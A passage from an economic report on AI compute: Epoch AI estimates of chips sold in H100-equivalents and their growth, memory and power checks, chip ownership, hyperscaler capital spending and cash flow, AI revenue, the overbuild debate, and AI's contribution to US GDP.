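"8-bit" is the precision of the numbers the chip processes. Epoch AI chose it because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference and, at the major AI companies, for training. Another precision would usually give much the same ratios, because most chips work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long.

### Margins of error and omissions

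Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate, so an estimate of a million chips would have an interval of about 670,000 to 1.5 million. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, which supplies more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so the world total is more reliable than the estimates for most other designers. The Trainium2 episode is a reason to be cautious about the intervals for those other designers.

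The database leaves out several smaller chip programmes, including Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and the chips of start-ups such as Cerebras. Meta said in March 2026 that it had installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's capacity. Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips probably make up less than 10 per cent of world capacity. The database also excludes gaming processors, although people can run small AI models on them.

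Other simplifications make the total overstate the amount of working equipment. Epoch AI counts chips when suppliers deliver them, before data-centre operators install them and switch them on. If the stock tripled every year and installation took three months, working capacity would be about 24 per cent below the total sold. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little because the stock is so new. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 make up only about 8 per cent of the total to the end of 2025.

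### Capacity since 2022

The table adds up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026, which include its original, excessive figure for Trainium2.

| Period | H100-equivalents sold | Total since the start of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million | 0.28 million |
| 2023 | 1.29 million | 1.57 million |
| 2024 | 5.31 million | 6.88 million |
| January–September 2025 | 9.66 million | 16.54 million |

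Epoch AI first released the database on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later description of its methods gave about 20 million, of which chipmakers had sold more than 10 million in 2025. The increase doesn't mean that 5 million were added in a few months, because the January estimates for Nvidia stopped in October 2025 and left out most of that year's last quarter.

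In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that new capacity in 2025 was 2.7 times as large as in 2024, while the total stock tripled. These findings are consistent with each other. The table puts new capacity in 2024 at 5.31 million, and 2.7 times that would be 14.3 million. Adding this to the 6.88 million already sold gives 21.2 million, about three times the stock a year earlier.

### Growth depends on the starting date

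Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of growth in quarterly sales, 3.3-fold a year, includes the surge of 2023 that its October estimate of about 2.5-fold leaves out. The surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when Nvidia was selling its new H100. In the January figures sales rise from 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, or 5.9-fold. If sales grew sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two, their average yearly growth would be:

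(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) = 3.3

A fourth year at 2.5-fold would reduce the average to 3.1, even though growth hadn't slowed since the first year.

A trend fitted to the January data from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 already gives slower growth, about 2.7-fold a year. The starting date therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the fall from 3.3 to 2.5. The rest would have to come from newer sales and revisions to older estimates, such as the one for Trainium2.

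The January estimate was also sensitive to the figures at the start and end of the period. It appears to include the last quarter of 2025, for which Epoch AI had only a few weeks of Nvidia's sales. Without that quarter, growth is about 3.9-fold a year, near the top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The estimates for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, which makes growth look faster than it was. Epoch AI expects the effect to be minimal, but it estimates that those companies' chips made up about 25 per cent of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024. If only Nvidia and Google are counted, the 3.9-fold figure falls to about 3.5.

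Growth looks even slower over a longer period. An older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia, shows growth of 2.3 times a year since 2019. This suggests that 2023 was an exceptional year and that growth has since returned to roughly its earlier pace.

Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had begun shipping its Rubin chips by October 2026, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its latest financial quarter, in July.

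Nvidia sold about 1.21 million AI chips in both the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, but the total computing capacity of the chips sold rose by 37 per cent as Blackwell B200s replaced Hopper H100s. If the Rubin generation has a similar effect, growth in computing capacity should pick up in the sales figures for late 2026 and early 2027. If it doesn't, the case for a real slowdown will be much stronger.

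### Memory and the capacity to run agents

Peak operations per second are a reasonable measure of a chip's capacity for training, but less useful for inference. To produce each token, a chip has to read from memory both the model's parameters, which are the numbers learned in training, and stored data about the text so far. Reading this data often takes longer than the calculations, so a chip with faster or larger memory can serve more users even if its peak operations per second are no higher.

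An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have about the same peak speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. If a model's parameters take up 600 gigabytes and each task in progress needs another 10, eight H100s, with 640 gigabytes in all, have room for four tasks at once. Eight H200s, with 1,128 gigabytes, have room for 52.

Nvidia's prices also suggest that buyers value more than computing speed. Epoch AI's database lists the same 8-bit speed for the B200 and B300, but the B300 costs about $43,000 and the B200 about $37,000. Epoch AI thinks the main reason is the B300's extra memory, about 100 gigabytes, which doesn't affect its H100-equivalent figure.

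Memory matters especially for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps and must keep a lot of text available. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent could therefore do about 77 per cent more agentic work than a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6 = 1.77).

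This large difference matters to anyone watching for transformative AI, because an economy in which AI agents did much of the work would need enough hardware to run them. That capacity has been growing much faster than chip sales in H100-equivalents suggest, though the exact rate depends on the workload Epoch AI chose for its index.

Demand for this kind of work may be growing even faster. Epoch AI analyzed how many users the available chips can serve and concluded that a shortage is probably near if present trends continue, particularly for tasks with long contexts. It expects the price of the best models to rise and everyday users to switch to smaller models, which are improving quickly.

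### A check from electricity

Electricity offers another way to estimate how many chips are running. Besides the overhead factor of 2.5 mentioned earlier, Epoch AI has used a factor of about two for the ratio of a data centre's total power to its chips' power rating, which is roughly the most they can draw continuously. Someone who knows a site's power capacity and its type of chip can work backwards:

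H100-equivalents = site power ÷ overhead ÷ chip's power rating × H100-equivalents per chip

The table uses an overhead of two and the power ratings in Epoch AI's database.

| Chip | Power rating | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per gigawatt of site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 watts | 0.32 | 390,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 700 watts | 0.77 | 550,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 watts | 0.67 | 670,000 |
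| Nvidia H100 | 700 watts | 1 | 710,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 watts | 2.53 | 900,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 watts | 2.53 | 1,050,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 960 watts | 2.33 | 1,210,000 |

A gigawatt of TPUv7s has about three times the computing capacity of a gigawatt of A100s, so power alone gives only a rough estimate of capacity. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which is also why computing capacity grows faster than electricity use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had grown about 2.5-fold a year and their power needs twofold. The number of chips in these systems and the performance of each chip had both grown 1.6-fold a year.

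The conversion works well for Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and its power at about 1.1 gigawatts. If each Trainium2 chip counts as 0.67 H100-equivalents, that capacity would be 1.04 million chips, with a combined rating of 520 megawatts. The campus's estimated power is 2.1 times that rating, which is close to the expected overhead.

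Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the chips it had counted worldwide would draw more than 10 gigawatts. Multiplying that by 2 to 2.5 to account for overheads gives 20 to 25 gigawatts, or 175 to 220 terawatt-hours a year if every data centre ran at full power. In July Epoch AI put AI's consumption at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state. Estimates of world consumption based on chip sales can't be used to check those sales. Figures for all data centres are also of limited help because they include ordinary servers.

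Researchers can make a more independent check by examining individual sites. Satellite images show when new buildings and cooling equipment appear, and construction and power permits often give their planned capacity. The 86 sites that Epoch AI had covered by September 2026 had computing capacity equal to 44 per cent of its sales-based estimate. If the site estimates are right, the true total is at least 44 per cent of the sales-based figure. They don't set an upper limit, because nobody knows how many chips are at sites that researchers haven't found.

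Site data are better for tracking the largest data centres. The capacity of the largest site rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in August 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Prometheus had less than 4 per cent of the world total, so the largest site's capacity is a better guide to how large a single training run could be than to AI's overall capacity. By November 2026 the largest site was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

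### Who owns and uses the chips, and where they are

Often one company buys an AI chip and another uses it, and the chip may be in a third company's building. The table gives examples from Epoch AI's data on large sites.

| Data centre | Country | Owner | User | H100-equivalents in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | Oracle | OpenAI | 510,000 |
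| Colossus 1 | United States | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | 280,000 |
| Sines | Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | 32,000 |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. As ownership becomes more concentrated, the accounts of these few companies become a better guide to the whole build-up. The companies rent much of their capacity to others, so the share they use themselves may be smaller than the share they own.

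Chip use is harder to measure because AI developers rarely say how many chips they have. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from the company's annual figures for electric power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additional power went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at about that time, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. Epoch AI keeps the chips from earlier years in the total.

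OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold each year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The world's stock of computing capacity tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share grew. Anthropic's capacity was probably growing even faster. Much of the world's AI computing capacity was still outside the leading developers' use, so these developers could add capacity by taking over existing chips, without any growth in the world total.

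Epoch AI uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to track where AI chips go. It estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, and the rest to other countries. Customs records miss smuggled chips, and a chip's location doesn't show who benefits from it, because companies can rent computing capacity in other countries over the internet.

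## Spending on compute and the revenue behind it

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Their capital expenditure covers land, data-centre buildings, servers and networking equipment. All five report it every quarter as purchases of property and equipment in the cash-flow statements they file with the US securities regulator. The filings have machine-readable labels, so Epoch AI extracts the same line from each company's accounts instead of relying on the totals in press releases.

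Companies also quote a broader figure that includes finance leases. Under a finance lease, a company gets a building or equipment now and pays for it over several years, much like buying on credit. The broader figure counts the lease's full value at signing, when the cash figure includes almost none of it. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $75.9 billion in cash in the third quarter of 2026, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives $78.7 billion with finance leases included. The cash figure is better for judging whether a company can afford its spending, and the broader one for judging how much capacity it is adding.

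### Spending and plans for 2026

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the hyperscalers' spending at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Spending grew by 73 per cent in 2025 and should grow by 87 per cent in 2026. The $777 billion must include an estimate for the end of the year, and it is 5 per cent above the top of the four largest companies' own plans, which Fitzgerald collected after their third-quarter results.

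| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | As of July | As of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $630 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

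Microsoft cut its plan because other companies were late delivering capacity to it, so the small fall in the total since July isn't a sign of weaker demand. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, including $210 billion in the third quarter. They would have to spend another $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter to meet their plans.

Oracle plans to spend $90–95 billion in its financial year to May 2027, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculates in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that the total for the year, including SpaceX, could reach $828 billion.

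Analysts have repeatedly underestimated compute spending. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Vanguard reports a consensus forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and $1.1–1.2 trillion a year for the three years after that. Analysts therefore expect spending to level off after 2027, but their record gives little reason to trust that date.

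### Railways, telecoms and data centres

Comparisons with earlier investment booms usually express spending as a share of GDP. American railway investment rose from 0.2 per cent of GDP in 1830 to a peak of 2.6 per cent in 1854, according to the White House chapter. The telecoms boom of the late 1990s was smaller. The trade body USTelecom puts American broadband providers' capital spending at about $118 billion at its peak in 2000, which was roughly 1.2 per cent of GDP. Epoch AI estimates that American investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share of 0.7 per cent.

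| Investment | Share of US GDP | What the share covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1854 | 2.6% | Investment in American railways | White House |
| Telecoms, 2000 | about 1.2% | Capital spending by American broadband providers | USTelecom |
| Computing infrastructure, early 2026 | 1.4% | Data centres, hardware and networking in the United States | Epoch AI |
| Four hyperscalers, plans for 2026 | about 2.3% | All their capital spending, worldwide | Fitzgerald |

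The last share assumes American GDP of about $32 trillion. It is close to the railway peak partly because it includes data centres abroad and Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI's figure is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the AI boom had passed the telecoms peak by early 2026 and was a little over half the size of the railway boom, though the figure still includes spending on ordinary computing that predates the AI boom.

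Computing equipment also wears out or becomes outdated much sooner than railways. About 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. A company that buys too many AI chips in 2026 therefore has only a few years to find customers for them, whereas a railway company that overbuilt in 1854 still had usable track 20 years later.

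### Higher prices or more computing

As with TSMC's sales, dividing the growth in spending by the growth in price gives the growth in quantity. Suppose a company raises its server budget from $50 billion to $75 billion while the price of a server rises by 20 per cent. It can buy 25 per cent more servers (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). At the old price those servers would have cost $62.5 billion, so half of the extra $25 billion pays for more servers and half for higher prices. If each new server also does 40 per cent more computation, the computing capacity the company buys rises by 75 per cent (1.25 × 1.4), compared with a 50 per cent rise in spending, even though each server costs more.

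Some prices rose in 2026. The investment bank Jefferies said in May that a shortage had given the world's three main DRAM makers unprecedented power over prices, according to *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Rents on existing chips rose too. Oracle said that in the quarter to August it had renewed or resold every GPU rental contract that expired, at prices averaging 20 per cent above the old ones, according to ChannelNews' *Oracle : croissance de 30% au premier trimestre*.

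Rental prices are especially useful because the chips stay the same. A customer whose rate for a GPU rises from $2.00 to $2.40 an hour gets no more computing for the extra 40 cents. Rents on old chips normally fall as better ones come out, so an increase suggests that demand grew faster than supply. Oracle's figure covers only its own expiring contracts, and the company had an interest in reassuring investors. But Alphabet was also short of capacity, and it warned in July that it was adding more expensive capacity from other cloud companies, according to S&P Global (2026).

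Most of the growth in spending seems to have bought more computing capacity. The four largest companies' cash spending was 93 per cent higher in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. The total capacity of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If spending on chips grew in line with total spending, the price of an H100-equivalent fell by about 23 per cent (1.93 ÷ 2.5 = 0.77). This estimate is rough because chips may have taken a growing share of spending, in which case their price fell by less.

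### What capital expenditure leaves out or counts wrongly

Much of this spending is not for AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) forecast that AI infrastructure would make up about 75 per cent of the five companies' spending in 2026. At that share, about $550 billion of the four largest companies' planned spending would be for AI. The share differs between companies. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65 per cent, of Amazon's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter, and some of the AWS spending was for ordinary cloud services.

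Soto and colleagues warn that capital expenditure could increasingly understate investment in AI because the hyperscalers are leasing more of their data centres. At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion of obligations, mostly for leases that hadn't begun, and $924 billion of commitments to future purchases. None of this was in its capital expenditure yet. When Alphabet rents computing from another cloud company, the payments are an operating cost and may never appear in capital expenditure.

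Companies can also build through a separate vehicle that they only partly own. Meta has a 20 per cent stake in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It has to invest about $8.2 billion of this, and its partners provide the rest. Meta will pay rent once its leases start in 2028 and 2029. A total of the hyperscalers' spending would therefore miss most of the cost of these sites. Adding the landlords' spending would include that cost, but could count other buildings twice, because the broader measure of capital expenditure already includes the value of buildings that hyperscalers take on finance leases.

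Customer prepayments covered about $11.4 billion of Oracle's $28.5 billion of capital expenditure in the quarter to August. Some customers also supply their own chips, so Oracle's spending understates the size of its data centres.

Suppliers also help finance their customers. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which uses Amazon's data centres. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it renting the cloud company's computers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue although no outside customer has paid anything. The developer may later earn the money from its own customers, but until then the revenue is weak evidence of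 demand.

These stakes also distort profits. Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Over the 12 months to June, it spent $7.6 billion more on property and equipment than its operations generated in cash.

### When spending overtook operating cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests. Subtracting cash capital expenditure gives free cash flow. If free cash flow is positive, a company can pay for its data centres from its own business. Otherwise, it has to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

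In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted trends to the quarterly capital expenditure and operating cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure was growing by about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow by about 23 per cent, so the ratio of spending to cash flow was rising by 38 per cent a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23). At that rate, spending would rise from 85 per cent of cash flow to 100 per cent in six months. Epoch AI projected that the five companies' combined capital expenditure would equal their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier gave dates between the second and fourth quarters, and a seasonal adjustment delayed the projected date by about a quarter.

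As expected, the five companies spent more than they generated in the third quarter. They spent $230 billion and generated $199 billion, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, isn't an obvious authority on technology companies, but the companies' own figures give almost the same result.

| Company | Free cash flow in the latest quarter | When Epoch AI's trend reached zero |
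|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | first quarter of 2027 |
| Oracle (June–August) | −$5.4 billion | before mid-2026 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |
| Total | −$31.5 billion | around the third quarter of 2026 |

Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than their trends implied. A $5.2 billion European fine and the cost of building up a stock of TPUs for sale lowered Alphabet's figure, but it would still have been −$3.9 billion without the fine.

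Whether the companies show a deficit depends partly on the period and on which companies are included. Over the first nine months of 2026, the five spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion in cash, a deficit of $14 billion, according to Murugaboopathy. It was the first deficit in data going back to 2011. Without Oracle, the other four had a surplus of $1.3 billion over the same nine months. Their surplus over the 12 months to September was $62 billion, because they generated much more cash than they spent in the last quarter of 2025. Amazon collects a lot of cash in the holiday season, so the five could briefly return to surplus without any change in the trend.

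Customer prepayments make Oracle's finances look stronger than they are, because companies normally count them as operating cash flow. If Oracle received the whole $11.4 billion in prepayments in the quarter to August, about half of the $23 billion operating cash flow that Oracle (2026) reported was payment for equipment it had yet to provide.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. A $6 million server reduces cash by the full amount when the company pays for it, but reduces profit by only $1 million a year for six years. All five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI published its analysis. But they now depend more on outside investors. In the third quarter Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt, while Alphabet raised $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares. The five also cut share buybacks by 83 per cent in the first nine months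 of the year.

Some investors were unhappy with this. Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6 per cent after its results, and on 30 October Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from Intel. But lenders continued to lend, and Epoch AI concluded from an August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in the leading developers' computing power.

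### Revenue from AI

OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI directly, so their revenue is the clearest measure of what customers will pay for it. Both companies' revenue was growing more than threefold a year in late 2024, according to the White House chapter. Recent figures are run rates, which are usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. A growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue over the past year. If revenue triples every year, a company with a run rate of $60 billion had about $36 billion in revenue over the last 12 months.

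OpenAI's finance chief said that its revenue run rate passed $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*), which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. Press reports in August had put it at just over $40 billion, so the newer figure implies a very large increase in a few weeks. Reuters cited one unnamed source who said Anthropic's run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). If both figures are right, the two companies' combined run rate is about $135 billion.

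That is less than a fifth of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, but the comparison is too harsh because the equipment will earn money for several years. A fairer one spreads the cost over the life of the equipment. Suppose that three-quarters of Vanguard's total for 2024–2026 was for AI, or $1.075 trillion. Suppose also that 65 per cent of this went on equipment that lasts six years and 35 per cent on buildings that last 20. The yearly cost would be:

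$1.075 trillion × (0.65 ÷ 6 + 0.35 ÷ 20) = $135 billion

The two developers' revenue would therefore just cover depreciation on three years of AI investment, leaving nothing for electricity, staff or interest. The consensus forecast of $1.1 trillion in spending in 2027 would add about $104 billion to yearly depreciation on the same assumptions.

This spending also earns returns beyond the developers' revenue. *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) puts the run rate of Microsoft's AI business at $37 billion, up 123 per cent in a year. Meta earns its return mainly through better advertising. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 39 per cent at AWS, 48 per cent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 per cent at Google Cloud, according to 张. Adding the cloud companies' revenue to the developers' would count some money twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic are large cloud customers.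 If a business pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays AWS $60 of it, the two companies report $160 of revenue between them, but the outside customer has paid only $100.

### Is it an overbuild?

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia made the best-known case that the industry is building too much. He calculated that AI needed $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its spending. He took Nvidia's chip sales of about $150 billion a year, doubled them to cover buildings and energy, and doubled the result to leave the chips' users a 50 per cent gross margin. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach (2026) compared the $600 billion with actual revenue of $50–100 billion in spring 2026. He also argued that the cost of running models was falling so quickly that existing chips might become worthless before they had paid for themselves.

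Cahn's calculation dates from 2024, and revenue and spending have both grown a lot since then. It also requires a single year's revenue to cover the cost of equipment that lasts several years. The evidence so far is against the fear that old chips will soon be worthless, since Oracle could rent them out again for 20 per cent more. Cheaper AI can also increase demand enough to keep old chips in use. As 24/7 Wall St. points out, Epoch AI's cash-flow trend doesn't account for the possibility that the new data centres will make operating cash flow grow faster.

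The companies talk as if they expect something very large. Amazon called the expansion a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that AWS could bring in $1 trillion a year in revenue within five to ten years. That would be about 1 per cent of present world output, so Amazon's investment could be very profitable without AI changing the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Executives who expected only a very profitable new kind of software might still spend at the present rate, particularly if they feared losing customers to a rival that built more.

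Signed contracts support the expansion, but the revenue from them is less certain than their size suggests. Oracle had $664 billion of contracted future revenue in August and expected about half of it to become sales within three years. OpenAI is one of its largest customers, so much of that revenue depends on whether OpenAI can raise or earn enough to pay.

Rental prices will be a better guide to whether the industry has overbuilt once the factories and data centres now under construction are running. If it has, rents on older chips should fall steeply, companies should write down the value of their servers, and free cash flow should recover because they stop buying. If demand is real, older chips should stay in use, and free cash flow should recover while spending remains high. According to 张, S&P Global Ratings expects six hyperscalers to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and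 to recover by 2029.

AI revenue from customers outside the industry would have to be much higher before anyone could tell a transformation from a merely profitable expansion. The world pays about $50 trillion a year for human labour, so $1 trillion of annual AI revenue would equal only 2 per cent of that. If AI were taking over a large part of human work, its revenue should keep multiplying well beyond what businesses now spend on software and cloud services, unless competition pushed prices down as fast as use grew.

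## AI in the national accounts

Gross domestic product is the value of what a country produces in a given period. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates it mainly by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Data centres and the servers inside them count as investment in GDP. Consumption, investment and government spending all include goods from abroad, so statisticians subtract imports to leave only what the country produced.

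Suppose an American company buys $100 of servers, $80 of which is imported equipment. Investment rises by $100, imports rise by $80, and GDP rises by $20, which is the value of the American parts and labour. The imported equipment has no effect on GDP, because the $80 is added as investment and subtracted as imports.

GDP calculations subtract imports of AI equipment but also add the same equipment to investment or inventories, so the subtraction is not a real loss. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ* (2026), cited an estimate that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concluded that AI investment was holding growth back. The estimate leaves out the equipment's addition to investment or inventories.

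The price of an imported server can include American work. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make them, and much of the server assembly also takes place abroad. Suppose a US company spends $100 on a project, including $80 on imported servers, and $30 of that $80 pays for chip design in California. Statisticians should then record the $30 as an export of services, and the project would add $50 to GDP. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, warn that official figures may not capture all of this income. If the figures missed the full $30, the measured addition would be only $20.

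### AI investment and growth in 2025

The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to build one from broader categories. Soto and colleagues combine software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for net exports of computers and their parts. They calculate each category's contribution approximately as follows:

contribution to annualised growth ≈ share of GDP × quarterly growth after inflation × 4

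A category that made up 1 per cent of GDP and grew by 10 per cent in a quarter would add about 0.4 percentage points to the annual rate of GDP growth for that quarter. The full formula has a small extra term because the official annual rate compounds growth over four quarters.

Some imported computers go to households and count as consumption, not investment. The trade figures don't separate the two, so Soto and colleagues subtract only a fraction of computer imports, equal to the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. During a data-centre boom, businesses probably buy a larger share of imported computers than that, so the method would subtract too little and make AI's contribution look too large.

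The categories also include office software and power lines that have nothing to do with AI, and leave out communication equipment, some of which goes into data centres. Another approach is to extend the trend from before 2023 and treat any investment above it as AI investment. Soto and colleagues warn that this becomes less reliable over time because other changes also push investment away from the old trend.

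They found that these categories contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, with software and computers contributing the most. The net contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter because jumps in imports offset much of the investment.

Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, give figures for the first three quarters of 2025. Investment in information-processing equipment and software added more than 1 percentage point to growth in the first quarter before subtracting imports, and almost 0.3 points after subtracting them. Computer imports had grown at an annual rate of 236 per cent. The table gives their figures and the gross contribution of computers alone, from FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026).

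| Percentage points of annualised growth | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and related equipment, before subtracting imports | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| All technology investment, after subtracting imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

On these rounded figures, technology investment accounted for about 15 per cent of growth over the three quarters, though Carpinelli and colleagues put the share at around 20 per cent. Consumer spending contributed about four times as much.

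Some economists had attributed much more of the growth to AI. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 92 per cent of the growth in demand in the first half of 2025. That figure includes demand for imported equipment.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates how much smaller the economy would have been without the data-centre build-out. It uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model, in which extra demand raises interest rates and higher rates reduce house-building. In the model, the build-out alone raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, mainly because so much of the equipment was imported. The build-out and the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, together raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent. Furman stresses that these estimates come from a single model, and they exclude any gains in productivity.

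GDP can also be calculated by adding up each industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it bought from other businesses. Using this method, Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40 per cent of growth in that half-year. The contribution is larger because it includes services from data centres already running, as well as new investment. But it also includes a lot of computer business unrelated to AI.

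### The third quarter of 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A month later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent in the second quarter. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported that, in the advance estimate, investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in information-processing equipment and 9.6 per cent in software.

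Imports grew quickly too. The economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. By this calculation, nearly all of the quarter's growth came from the rest of the economy.

Chinn's figures leave out the construction of data centres and power stations, which relies much more on American labour, so AI's net contribution was probably positive. Some equipment may also have been in storage. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), James Hamilton attributed most of the improvement on the previous quarter to inventories. If a server arrives in September and its buyer installs it in November, it should count as inventory in the third quarter and as investment in the fourth.

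### Who buys AI services

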